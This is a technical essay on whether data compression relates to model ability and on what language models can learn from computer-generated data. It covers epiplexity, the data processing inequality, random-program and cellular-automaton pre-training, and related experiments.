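The result doesn't show that compression alone is enough. Liao and Gu designed the network by hand so that rotating a puzzle or swapping its colours would make no difference, and they built in operations such as shifting a grid by one cell. They used the benchmark's training puzzles to guide this design, so human knowledge of the task entered through the architecture instead of the data. A program that searched through combinations of rules, with no neural network, solved 40% of a different set of ARC puzzles.

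The description length in step 3 is also incomplete because it leaves out the network's weights. Even at one bit each, they would take 76,000 bits, while eight grids of 20 by 20 cells in ten colours take about 10,600 bits uncompressed. With the weights included, the system therefore doesn't make a typical puzzle smaller. Penalising the information in the code clearly helps the system find rules, but much of its success comes from a network that makes the right kind of rule easy to express.

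CompressARC remains interesting because it needed so little data, but systems with far more training score much higher. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to work out the rules and the goal of an unfamiliar game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this benchmark in September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the model's successor, has reached 100% with a special test setup.

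### Predicting a sequence and finding its rule

A model can compress a sequence well without being able to produce the rule behind it. A model that gives each next number in a long run of even numbers a probability of 99% needs only about 0.015 bits to encode each one. However, a program that prints the same run must have exactly the right start, step and end.

Yoran, Zheng and colleagues (2025) measured this second skill in *The Kolmogorov Test* by giving models a sequence of bytes and asking for the shortest program that would print it. The natural sequences came from speech recordings, Wikipedia and human DNA, mostly in 128-byte pieces. The artificial ones came from random programs in a small language with operations such as counting up, repeating, reversing and interleaving. A program counted as correct only if it reproduced every byte.

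GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading general model at the time of the test, wrote a correct program for 44.7% of the artificial sequences. On natural data its success rate ranged from 36.4% to 83.8%, but the higher scores are misleading. Yoran and colleagues inspected a sample of correct programs from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, and more than 95% of those for natural data merely repeated the input in some form. For every type of data, GPT-4o's correct programs were on average longer than the gzipped sequence. Many of the errors were miscounts, such as repeating a character the wrong number of times.

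Yoran and colleagues then trained models on a million pairs of random programs and their outputs. The larger one, with 8 billion weights, wrote correct programs for 92.5% of new artificial sequences and compressed them better than gzip or a language model with arithmetic coding. On natural sequences of 128 bytes, its programs were correct at most 0.1% of the time. Learning to find rules in computed data had not given it a general ability to find rules. However, nobody knows the shortest programs for the natural sequences, so it is unclear how much better any system could have done.

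These models date from 2024, and more recent evidence from ARC suggests that the gap has narrowed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system in which copies of a pre-trained model write, test and revise programs that transform the grids. The system scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. The task is easier in one respect, since the programs don't have to be short, but it requires finding a rule that explains the examples. The system also had extensive training on human data and could check its programs against the examples.

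### Does compression cause ability?

The claim that compression brings ability has to be about compressing many kinds of data, including data that are hard to predict without the abilities in question. Otherwise gzip is an obvious counterexample, because it compresses almost anything a little and can do nothing else. Gzip could be excluded as a weak compressor, since it reduces text to 32.3% of its original size, while Chinchilla reduces it to 8.3%. Huang and colleagues claim a correlation only among well-trained models. But FLAC can't be excluded for weakness, because it beats the neural networks on 24-bit music, and it has no other skills either.

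There is also a mathematical reason why a good compressor may be useless as a predictor. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) proved in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* that next-token predictors are equivalent, to within two bits per file, to compressors that preserve alphabetical order. These compressors give earlier codewords to files that come earlier in alphabetical order, so a search through the codewords can recover the probability of each next token. Arithmetic coding preserves this order, but other compressors need not.

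Without it, the equivalence can fail badly. Suppose each file consists of a million pseudorandom bits, followed by the 128-bit seed from which a short program computed them. A compressor can store the seed and discard the rest. A predictor has to predict the pseudorandom bits before it reaches the seed. If the generator is secure, no practical method can guess them better than a coin flip, so the predictor needs about a million bits to encode the file. Mazor and colleagues proved that such gaps exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of cryptography assumes that these functions exist. The case for a link between compression and ability therefore applies to prediction, not to every method of making files smaller.

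A more serious objection is that scale could explain the correlation without either measure causing the other, since larger models with more training data tend to compress better and score higher. But size and data are better seen as ways to lower the loss than as a rival explanation for the scores. A large network with random weights has no abilities, and it acquires them in pre-training, which directly optimizes only the loss. A base model also answers questions using the same next-token probabilities that determine its loss.

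Even so, models with the same loss can differ in ability. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained networks to fill in missing words in artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Once a network was close to that minimum, further training still improved its results on other tasks, and larger networks did better than smaller ones with nearly the same loss. The networks represented the text differently internally, and this affected the results because the researchers trained them further, or trained a simple classifier on their internal states, before testing them. Two models with identical probabilities would give identical answers if tested directly. Real language models are also much further from the minimum, and at that distance a model with a lower average loss can be worse at in-context learning, as happened with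 Cowsik and colleagues' grammar-trained models.

Training for a test can more directly separate a model's scores from how well it compresses text in general. Huang and colleagues cite a case in which adding multiple-choice questions to the training data raised a model's score by more than 10 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Its score didn't change on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering choices. Defenders of the link between compression and capability can reply that the extra training lowered the loss on multiple-choice questions, so scores still followed compression of the relevant text. That is plausible, but it weakens the claim, because compression can account for almost any score after the fact if researchers may choose a new text for every benchmark. The claim is informative only when they fix the text in advance, as Huang and colleagues did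 with their broad collections.

The choice of text is decisive for a loop that generates its own data. All the models in the two correlation studies learned from human text, so a lower loss on similar text was a reasonable sign of broader skill. A model trained only on generated programs may have a different mix of skills, so researchers would need to test its abilities directly as well as measure its compression.

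## Can a model learn anything new from data that a computer made?

Information theory has a theorem that seems to rule out any gain from generated data. The data processing inequality concerns a source $W$, data $X$ recorded from it, and new data $Y$ computed from $X$ alone. Let the mutual information $I(X;W)$ be the average number of bits that $X$ reveals about $W$. Then

$$I(Y;W)\le I(X;W).$$

Suppose a witness reports the result of a coin toss and is right 90% of the time. The report contains about 0.53 bits of information about the toss. Any number of translations, summaries and paraphrases of the report would together contain no more than that. Random choices in the paraphrasing don't help, because they are unrelated to the toss. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) makes the same point about training, where internal randomness can change what a model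 explores but adds no information about the source.

Kolmogorov complexity obeys a matching rule. If a program $f$ turns $x$ into $f(x)$, then

$$K(f(x))\le K(x)+K(f)+c$$

for a fixed constant $c$, because one can always describe the output by giving the input and the program. Language models normally pick their tokens with pseudorandom numbers, so their text follows entirely from the weights, the prompts and the random seed. By this measure, a trillion tokens of it contain hardly more information than the model and its prompts. A loop that starts from random weights looks even worse. In principle its code and its seed fix everything that happens during the run, so the trained network at the end has a Kolmogorov complexity little greater than the length of the code.

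Both theorems are correct, but they rule out too much when applied to learning. A mathematician would learn nothing by proving a theorem, since the axioms already implied it, and AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself, would have learned little beyond the rules. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the problem to an assumption both theorems share, that the learner has unlimited computing power. Such a learner can work out every consequence of what it has, so it learns nothing new from the result of a computation. A real learner has limited computing power, so it can learn something new by doing the computation or by getting the result from something that has done it.

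### Structure and noise under a time limit

Finzi and colleagues measure information with a two-part description, an idea that also guided CompressARC. The first part is a program that assigns probabilities to possible data. The second part encodes the actual data using those probabilities. They then add a time limit $T$, within which the program must be able both to produce samples and to calculate the probability of any data it is given. Among all programs that meet the limit, let $P^*$ be the one with the shortest total description:

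$$P^*=\arg\min_{P\in\mathcal P_T}\Big\{|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log_2 \tfrac{1}{P(X)}\big]\Big\}.$$

The epiplexity of the data is the length of this program, $S_T(X)=|P^*|$. It measures how much structure a learner with this much computing power can extract. The time-bounded entropy, $H_T(X)=\mathbb E[\log_2 1/P^*(X)]$, measures what still looks random to that learner.

$X$ stands for a whole dataset, and larger datasets justify longer programs. If a pattern takes 10,000 bits to describe and saves a thousandth of a bit per token, including it shortens the total description only when the dataset has more than ten million tokens. With less data, the shortest description leaves the pattern out, and the pattern is counted as noise.

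Secure pseudorandom generators, whose output no fast algorithm can tell from coin flips, show how far the new measures can depart from the old ones. Take one that turns a 256-bit seed into a million bits:

| Source of a million bits | Shannon entropy | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating digits, first digit random | 1 bit | A few bits | Almost none |
| Coin flips | 1,000,000 bits | About 1,000,000 bits | Almost none |
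| Secure generator, random 256-bit seed | 256 bits | Nearly 1,000,000 bits | Almost none |

The Shannon entropy of the last string is only 256 bits because the seed determines everything else. A learner with unlimited time could try all $2^{256}$ seeds, discard those that didn't fit the first few hundred bits, and predict the rest perfectly. No physical computer could finish that search. Finzi and colleagues prove that if fast algorithms can tell the generator's $n$-bit output from coin flips with an advantage of at most $\varepsilon$, then

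$$H_{\text{Poly}}>n-2-n\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad S_{\text{Poly}}\le c+n\varepsilon,$$

where "Poly" means that the program's running time may grow only as a polynomial in the length of the data. With $n$ at a million and $\varepsilon$ at one in a trillion, $n\varepsilon$ is a millionth of a bit. (The theorem is about what happens as seeds grow longer, so figures for one seed length are an illustration. It also assumes that secure generators exist.)

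The epiplexity is low even though a short program produced the string. Knowing the generator doesn't help without the seed, so including the generator would lengthen the description without saving any bits. The best program available treats every bit as a coin flip. For this learner, the computation created nearly a million bits of unpredictability but nothing it could learn. A loop could produce data like this indefinitely without improving.

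### Reading structure off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how they train. The simpler of their two methods is the scheme in which sender and receiver train the same network as the data arrive, with $P_i$ as the network that encodes token $Z_i$. By the end the receiver has the data and the trained network $P_M$. Subtracting what the data alone would cost under the final network leaves an estimate of the information in the network:

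$$S\approx\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\Big(\log_2\frac{1}{P_i(Z_i)}-\log_2\frac{1}{P_M(Z_i)}\Big).$$

This is the area between the loss curve and its final level. Suppose the loss averages 5 bits per token over the first million tokens, 3 over the second, and 2 over the third and fourth, where it settles. The loss is above its final level by 3 bits per token for the first million tokens and by 1 for the second, so the area is $3+1=4$ million bits. Coin flips give an area of zero because the loss never falls. A simple repeating pattern gives a tiny area because the loss falls almost at once. Finzi and colleagues repeat the calculation for networks of different sizes and training lengths, and keep the network with the shortest total description for each computing budget.

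The subtraction is a rule of thumb, because each code length is only an upper limit on the information it stands for, and the difference between two upper limits is not itself a limit. The estimates are typically several times larger than those from requential coding, the stricter method used in the main experiments, but the two methods mostly agree on which datasets contain more structure.

### Three rules that fit in a sentence each

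An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours, which allows 256 possible rules. Finzi and colleagues compared three:

- Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value.
- Rule 30 gives each cell its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1.
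- Rule 54 gives each cell its own value again, flipped if either neighbour is 1.

They ran each rule for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained transformers to predict the last row from the first, measuring the results over 100 million tokens. Under all three rules, the first row completely determines the last, so the last row has zero Shannon entropy given the first.

| Rule | Loss during training | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
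|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Falls quickly to its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Doesn't fall | High | Low |
| 54 | Keeps falling slowly with more computation | Medium | High |

Rule 15 shifts the row by one cell and flips every cell at each step. After an even number of steps the flips cancel out, so the network only has to copy cells from 48 places away. Rule 30 scrambles the row so thoroughly that the network can't predict it. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and change when they collide, and a network can learn to recognise them and predict where they will go.

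The three programs are about equally short and take about the same time to run, so a program's length and the computation it uses don't determine how much a learner will get from its output. Finzi and colleagues suggest avoiding transformations that are quick and simple to reverse, because these add little information of any kind. This would exclude rule 15, but it isn't enough, because it would still allow rule 30, which researchers believe is very hard to reverse and whose output was useless to the network.

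The structure in rule 54 also depends on how much compute the learner has. In a second experiment, with 64 steps, some networks predicted the final row directly while others first wrote out every fourth row along the way. With little compute, the direct networks did better, and their epiplexity rose as compute increased. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly gave a much shorter total description, and the estimated epiplexity dropped sharply. They had probably learned the rule itself and were running it. The travelling patterns had been shortcuts for a learner without enough compute for the full simulation. Finzi and colleagues expect such reversals to be uncommon with natural data, where any simple underlying program would take far too long to run.

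### Learning a method that the generator never used

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, used detective fiction to illustrate how a model can learn to do something that the generator of its data didn't do. To predict the murderer's name on the last page, a model has to work out who did it from the clues. The writer didn't have to, because a writer can choose the murderer first and plant the clues afterwards.

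Finzi and colleagues built a small version of this. A program draws a random table that gives, for each of eight symbols, the probabilities of the next symbol. It prints the table with some symbols' entries missing, then prints a sequence of 512 symbols drawn from the full table. The model can look up the probabilities if the current symbol's entry is present. Otherwise, it has to estimate them by counting what has followed that symbol so far, which the program never does.

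When one to seven entries were missing from the table, the networks' final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that both looks up entries and counts. The loss curves suggest that the networks learned to look up entries first and to count later. Epiplexity was higher in these cases than when the table was complete and looking up was enough, or when it was entirely missing and only counting could help.

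A harder version used rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells and hid up to five cells of the starting row. With $h$ cells hidden, there are $2^h$ equally likely starting rows, and the loss fell to $h$ bits, the lowest possible. The computation needed for training grew exponentially with $h$, as one would expect if the network ran every candidate row through the rule and eliminated those that didn't match the output. That procedure is more complicated than anything in the generator.

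So a network can learn methods from a short program's output that the program itself doesn't contain. No one has proved how much structure can be produced this way in general. Finzi and colleagues think that the length of the program that generated the data probably doesn't set a fixed limit on a model's epiplexity. But their theorem on high-epiplexity data guarantees only an amount that grows with the logarithm of the data's length, which is on the order of 20 bits for a million bits of data. The evidence for larger amounts comes from the experiments, where people decided what to hide. Hiding cells of rule 30 gave a solvable problem only because they hid so few, and a loop would have to find such problems without people choosing them.

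### Does the structure transfer?

A learner's progress on one dataset matters for general ability only if it helps elsewhere. Finzi and colleagues tested this with chess games from the website Lichess. One version of the data gave each game's moves followed by the final position, and the other gave the final position followed by the moves. In Shannon's theory the order makes no difference, because

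$$H(X)+H(Y\mid X)=H(Y)+H(X\mid Y).$$

The order of the data can make a large difference to a learner with limited time. Multiplying two large primes is easy, for example, but recovering them from their product is hard. In chess, working out the final position from the moves only requires following them, but predicting the moves from the position requires some idea of how a game could have got there. Networks of up to 160 million weights predicted position-first data less accurately than moves-first data, but learned more structure from it. With little compute the gap disappeared, probably because the networks learned only surface patterns common to both orderings.

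Finzi and colleagues then trained networks of 10 million weights from each group on 50,000 examples of two new tasks. The groups did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the position-first networks were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. Finzi and colleagues suggest that working backwards had taught these networks more about positions. However, the judging task also begins with a position, a format that only the position-first networks had practised, so familiarity may account for part of the gain. The games were also played by humans, so the experiment is better evidence about rearranging natural data than about generating new data.

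Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity doesn't guarantee better results on any particular task, because it measures how much structure a model has learned regardless of what that structure is about. *A Controlled Counterexample to Strong Proxy-Based Explanations of OOD Performance* (Li, 2026) constructs a case where this matters. Each sequence in its two datasets is a long patterned passage followed by a short clue to the answer the model must later give. Dataset A has elaborate passages, but only 10% of its sequences contain a usable clue. Dataset B has simpler passages, and 95% of its sequences contain one. A score meant to capture learned structure ranked A above B in all three training runs, yet in two of them the network trained on B did better when the passages changed and the clues kept their meaning. Li's score was essentially the lowest loss the network reached, which is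 a different quantity from epiplexity, so the result doesn't refute epiplexity as a measure. It does show that a model can learn a lot about parts of its data that don't help with the task.

The evidence that epiplexity predicts transfer is positive but limited. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a network on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a well-known text collection. Estimated epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven benchmarks, but with only five data points. They then chose training text by how much epiplexity it was likely to add. A model with 1.3 billion weights trained on this text averaged 43.3% on ten benchmarks, compared with 42.2% for ordinary sampling and 42.8% for the best earlier selection method. With 124 million weights, the gain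 over the earlier method was only 0.1 percentage points.

Su and colleagues also trained a generator by rewarding it for data that raised the learner's epiplexity, with no outside checker. The learner scored higher on GLUE, a set of language tests, than after training on text from a generator without the reward. This is closer to the loop, although both networks were already pre-trained.

### How much can a choice teach?

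Most practical loops don't train on everything a model writes. Something selects the better outputs, and it is possible to count how many bits the selection contributes. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, describe a method in which a student network trains only on samples that it generated itself. A teacher network decides which ones. Each step works as follows:

1. The student generates a numbered series of candidate batches, using a known random seed.
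2. The teacher accepts one of them, under a rule that gives accepted batches the same probabilities as batches the teacher would have written.
3. The method records the number of the accepted batch.
4. The student trains on that batch.

Anyone who has the student's starting weights, the training procedure, the seed and the list of numbers can repeat the training and get exactly the same student, without ever seeing the teacher. Everything the student got from the teacher must therefore be in the list. If $Q_t$ is the teacher's distribution at step $t$ and $P_t$ is the student's, the average number of bits recorded is at most

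$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)+2\log_2\!\big(1+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q_t\,\|\,P_t)\big)+5.21.$$

The first term dominates for large batches. Suppose the teacher has the correct probabilities for the four-symbol source, while the student assigns equal probability to A, B, C and D. The KL divergence between their distributions is 0.25 bits per symbol, so choosing a batch of 1,000 symbols takes about 250 bits, plus at most 21 bits of overhead. Spelling out a particular batch in the student's code would take 2,000 bits, but most of those would only specify which random sequence came up, and the student doesn't need that information.

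This makes requential coding a good way to estimate epiplexity, since it leaves out most of the randomness in the data. Qiu and colleagues used it to compare datasets of 5 billion tokens each. Random strings and trivially repeating ones contained very little learnable structure, images contained a substantial amount, and text contained the most. Finzi and colleagues had also found more learnable structure in text than in images, and more than 99% of the information in small images appeared random to the networks. One limitation of the method is that the recorded list can only grow, so it still counts things that the student learned early and later forgot.

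The student improves by training on its own samples, but the teacher had usually trained on real data, and its choices among those samples pass on what it learned. If teacher and student agree, the KL divergence between them is zero, so the teacher can accept the first candidate every time, and recording its choices takes only a few bits per batch, however long the batch is. A model that selects its own outputs by its own unchanged judgement is close to this case. Training may still shift its weights, because the samples are random, but the selection adds almost no information.

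The same accounting applies when a model writes eight answers and something else picks one for training. The choice has eight possible outcomes, so it conveys at most $\log_2 8=3$ bits, and it conveys that much only if the model gave each answer the same probability of being picked. If the model's top-ranked answer is picked 90% of the time and the other seven share the rest equally, the choice conveys about 0.75 bits on average. A million choices among eight convey at most 3 million bits, or 375 kilobytes. A person who writes a new answer of 200 words supplies roughly 1,000 bits, at the 0.85 bits per byte that good compressors need for Wikipedia text.

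Adding candidates helps slowly, since going from eight to sixteen adds only one bit. The student also has to produce something worth choosing. In requential coding, finding an acceptable batch takes about $2^{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ candidates, which is impractical for the 250 bits in the example. Qiu and colleagues avoid the search in their experiments by letting the teacher write the batches and calculating how many bits the choices would have required. A loop that selects from the model's own samples can't do that. If an improvement requires 30 bits of selection, the model has to write about a billion answers to be likely to produce a suitable one.

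Choosing one of the eight answers conveys at most 3 bits, but that limit doesn't measure how useful the choice is. A random choice would also take 3 bits to record and would teach nothing, while a proof checker's choice might identify the only correct proof. The checker's verdict follows from the proof and the rules of logic, so it would give no information to a learner with unlimited computing power, but it is informative for one that couldn't have predicted it.

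### Consequences and facts

Computation can therefore give a limited learner things it didn't have, such as the patterns of rule 54, a method for inferring missing inputs, or the knowledge that a proof is valid. These all follow from existing rules. The data processing inequality still applies fully to facts about the world that don't follow from anything the learner has.

In an opinion poll, a random sample of 1,000 people measures support for a candidate with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A model trained on their answers could generate a million artificial respondents, but the uncertainty would still be at least 3 points, even though an analyst who treated them as real people would calculate a margin of 0.1. *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge* (2026) proves the general result using Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can pin down an unknown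 quantity. An artificial sample never contains more Fisher information than the real sample used to generate it.

Many useful facts fall between these cases. An astronomer who knows the present positions and motions of the Earth, Moon and Sun can calculate the date of an eclipse centuries ahead, and a model trained on such calculations may learn dates that appear in no book. The dates follow from the positions and motions, but somebody had to measure those first. A loop can likewise draw consequences from facts already stored in the model's weights, and any errors in those facts carry over into the consequences.

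Finzi and colleagues raise the possibility that a sufficiently precise simulation could replace all natural data, since physical processes produced those data. Such a simulation would need the laws of physics and the right starting conditions, which would both have to come from observation. A weather simulation with invented starting conditions can produce realistic storms. A model could learn from them how storms develop, but not whether it rained in Paris on a particular day.

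## What do models learn from the output of random programs?

A network can learn the travelling patterns of rule 54. To find out whether such learning carries over to other kinds of data, researchers train a network on an artificial source that doesn't adapt to the learner, then test it on those other kinds.

### Random programs

Grau-Moya and colleagues tested their theory that a network trained on the output of random programs would approach Solomonoff's predictor. They built a small universal machine with seven instructions, 200 memory cells and an output alphabet of 17 symbols. The machine skips unmatched brackets, so every string of instructions is a valid program. Each program could run for up to 1,000 steps and print up to 256 symbols. Most random programs print nothing interesting, so they changed the sampling probabilities, which raised the yield of interesting programs 137-fold.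 They then trained five kinds of network, each in three sizes, on up to about 16 billion symbols.

The networks became good at predicting the output of new programs, but made more errors on longer ones. Grau-Moya and colleagues then tested them on 15 algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings, and on random binary sequences in which the probability of the next digit depends on a varying number of earlier digits. Transformers benefited most from the random programs on the 15 tasks, but the researchers describe the benefit as a "small increase in accuracy". LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory, did best on the binary sequences.

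The baseline was a predictor that gives every symbol the same probability, so a network could beat it just by tracking which symbols are common in a sequence. Transformers trained directly on the test tasks, in sequences of 256 symbols, still failed on sequences of 1,024, which suggests that they had not learned fully general procedures.

### Noise passed through random networks

Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, used LSTMs with random weights instead of random programs. They run efficiently on graphics processors, so they can do more computation in the same time. The procedure is as follows:

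1. Fill a store with sequences of 512 characters. Half are random characters, and half repeat a single character.
2. Create an LSTM with new random weights.
3. Take some sequences from the store, let the LSTM write new ones in response to them, and put the new ones back.
4. Reset a few of these to noise or repetition.
5. Train a transformer on a random selection from the store, then return to step 2.

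Some sequences pass through many different networks this way, and each pass can add structure.

Bloem's theoretical case applies the reasoning behind Solomonoff's bound to classes of processes small enough to sample from. Let $C$ be such a class, and suppose the generator picks process $c$ with probability $p(c)$ and prints its output. The resulting mixture $m_C$ gives every string $x$ a probability of at least $p(c)\,p_c(x)$, a property called domination, so

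$$\log_2\frac{1}{m_C(x)}\le\log_2\frac{1}{p_c(x)}+\log_2\frac{1}{p(c)}.$$

If the generator picks a process one time in 1,000, a code built from the mixture needs at most about 10 bits more than a code built for that process, however long the data is.

Repeated passes enlarge the class. A process in the class can copy its input unchanged, so any output possible after $n$ passes is also possible after $n+1$. Bloem also proved that enough passes can reproduce any fixed number of steps of a universal Turing machine, because an LSTM can carry out one step of such a machine and random weights have some chance of producing that LSTM.

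The proof shows only that this chance is above zero, and the guarantee weakens with every step. Even if the chance were one in a million, 100 steps would add about 2,000 bits to the bound, while a whole sequence in the experiment takes only 4,096 bits uncompressed. The theorem gives reason to expect repeated passes to produce richer data, but we can infer little from it about how well a real network will predict.

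The no-free-lunch theorem is a general objection to training a model before knowing its task. No learner beats any other on average across all possible tasks, so a gain on some tasks must mean a loss on others. Bloem accepts this but assumes that real data come from a computable process, possibly with random inputs. This assumption excludes very little that anyone would want to predict, but it changes the average completely. Fewer than one string in 1,000 can be shortened by more than ten bits, so an average over all strings is almost entirely over noise.

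The assumption doesn't make every computable source easy to learn, though, because the extra term $\log_2(1/p(c))$ can be huge for a process that random networks seldom imitate. Bloem also concedes that "universal" slightly overstates the generality of the actual generator, which produces short sequences and rarely applies many passes.

Bloem trained transformers on about 20 million artificial sequences, then tested them zero-shot on Wikipedia, a German book, JavaScript code, Linux source code and several simple artificial sources. The baseline was a Markov model, which predicts each character from up to five preceding characters by counting what followed them earlier in the same passage. The transformers beat chance on every source. They clearly beat the Markov model on the real text and code, where larger transformers also did better than smaller ones.

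On most of the artificial sources, however, the Markov model did better than the transformers. In one source, every random string of six bits is followed by its mirror image. This rule can be written in one line of code, but the transformers didn't fully learn it. They had probably learned flexible ways to use repetition and frequency, which help a little almost everywhere in real text, but not how to find an exact rule.

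Bloem then continued training one model on Wikipedia and on Linux code. It reached a good loss about a million sequences sooner than a network that started from random weights, but the two ended at nearly the same loss. Pre-training had used 20 million artificial sequences to save those million real ones. That is inefficient for a single task, but it could be worthwhile if many users shared the pre-trained model or if real data were scarce. The model also kept most of its ability to predict other kinds of data.

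### Brackets, stacks and queues

Researchers can choose an artificial source whose structure resembles that of the data they care about, instead of sampling every kind of process. In *Injecting structural hints*, Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2023) trained a network on an artificial language with a single structural principle, and then on a limited amount of English, Japanese or Basque. They wanted to know which principles made human languages easier to learn. Training on artificial data before ordinary training on natural data is now called pre-pretraining.

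*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) compared four artificial languages. Hu, Petty and colleagues expected the best ones to have nested structure and to be simple enough for transformers to learn in a way that generalizes to longer strings.

| Language | Example | Effect on later learning of web text |
|---|---|---|
| One type of bracket, nested | `((()))` | Helped |
| Several types, nested | `([{}])` | Helped more |
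| Several types, allowed to cross | `([{])}` | Helped most |
| A string followed by its copy | `123123` | Hurt |

Random strings also hurt, so the gain didn't come from extra training alone. The researchers made imitations of the crossing-bracket data with the same frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples, but without the rule that every bracket must close. These imitations helped less than the original data.

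Among networks with 1 billion weights, one trained first on crossing brackets needed 33% fewer tokens than an ordinary one to reach the same loss (1.10 billion in total, compared with 1.63 billion). But the ordinary network had seen fewer than two tokens per weight, and a common rule of thumb recommends about 20. A head start looks largest early in training, so the reduction might have been smaller in a longer run.

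Hu and colleagues also found that the network reused what it had learned. A transformer's attention heads determine which earlier tokens it draws on. After the bracket phase, the researchers identified the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the whole network on web text and switched off the other half. The network predicted text much better than when they switched off heads at random.

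Different kinds of artificial data improve different skills. In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested whether small transformers could memorize 30 pairs of items and recall the partner of a given item. Training first on nested brackets raised accuracy from 10% to 98%. Training first on the output of a cellular automaton was more useful for adding numbers written backwards. Shuffling the symbols within each artificial sequence removed the benefit. In larger models, of up to 1.3 billion weights, making the first 0.1% to 0.3% of the training data artificial was enough to help. These models reached the same loss as models trained without artificial data, using 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics.

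Two sources of training data that look almost identical can have opposite effects. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) trained networks to follow instructions such as "add A, add B, remove one, add C" and then list what was left. With a stack, "remove one" removes the most recently added item, B, so the answer is C, A. The same instructions give B, C with a queue, because the oldest item is removed first.

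Practice with stacks made a model with 135 million weights better at questions that require several steps, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. It scored 3.9 points higher on one benchmark of such questions than an ordinary model given the same training on web text and the same practice on questions. A model that practised with queues instead did worse than the ordinary model. The stack-trained model's loss on web text was about the same as the ordinary model's, and slightly worse at 360 million weights, so choosing artificial data only by its effect on loss would have missed the benefit.

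### From simple automata to neural ones

Cellular automata let researchers vary the complexity of the data while keeping everything else fixed. In *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024) trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early language-model design, on data from each of many elementary rules. They then froze the inner layers and trained only new input and output layers on three later tasks. Two were puzzles, one about shapes that change colour and the other about shapes that change colour, turn and move at once. The third was to predict moves in games between strong chess players.

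Networks trained on rules with complex behaviour generally did better than those trained on rules that quickly became uniform or repetitive. Networks trained on some chaotic rules did poorly on the harder puzzle and on chess. Both results agree with the finding on epiplexity that a learner gains little from data that are either trivial or unpredictable to it. The networks trained on complex rules also used several earlier rows to predict the next, even though the rule uses only the current row. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these networks had learned a more elaborate method, and that this helped them on other tasks.

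Zhang and colleagues conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity", which is much more than the experiment supports. Nearly all the networks solved the puzzles with enough training, so they were scored on how quickly they reached 80% accuracy. Networks trained on complex rules learned the puzzles faster, but they still had to learn them from examples.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used a much more varied source, with a new rule for every sequence. They made each sequence as follows:

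1. Fill a grid of 12 by 12 cells at random, with ten possible states for each cell. Opposite edges of the grid join up.
2. Give a tiny neural network random weights. From the states of a cell and its eight neighbours, the network calculates probabilities for the cell's next state, nearly always with almost all the probability on one state.
3. Update all the cells at once, and repeat to get a series of grids.
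4. Divide each grid into 36 blocks of 2 by 2 cells. There are 10,000 possible blocks, and each has its own token.
5. Compress the sequence with gzip, and discard it unless the result is more than half the original size.

The gzip test removes rules whose grids freeze or repeat, but it doesn't separate rich structure from noise, because noise also compresses poorly. Noise is less of a problem here than it was with rule 30, where the network had to predict the result of 48 steps at once. Here the transformer predicts each grid from the earlier ones, which contain enough information to infer the local rule even when the series is chaotic. Since each sequence has its own rule, the transformer can't memorise rules and has to work them out through in-context learning.

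Lee and colleagues trained models of 400 million to 3 billion weights on 164 million of these tokens, then on ordinary text, mathematics or code. They report perplexity, which is 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits. A perplexity of 14 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 14 equally likely tokens. The table shows the final perplexity on new data after different first phases, each with the same number of tokens.

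| Main training data | No first phase | Automata | Nested brackets | Web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 14.66 | 13.82 | 14.36 | 14.69 |
| Mathematics | 8.11 | 7.70 | 7.91 | 8.14 |
| Code | 1.92 | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.89 |

Training on the automata's output reduced perplexity by 4% to 6%. The reduction in the first row saves 0.085 of 3.87 bits per token, which improves compression by about 2%. These models also reached the ordinary model's final perplexity up to 1.6 times faster, counting the artificial tokens.

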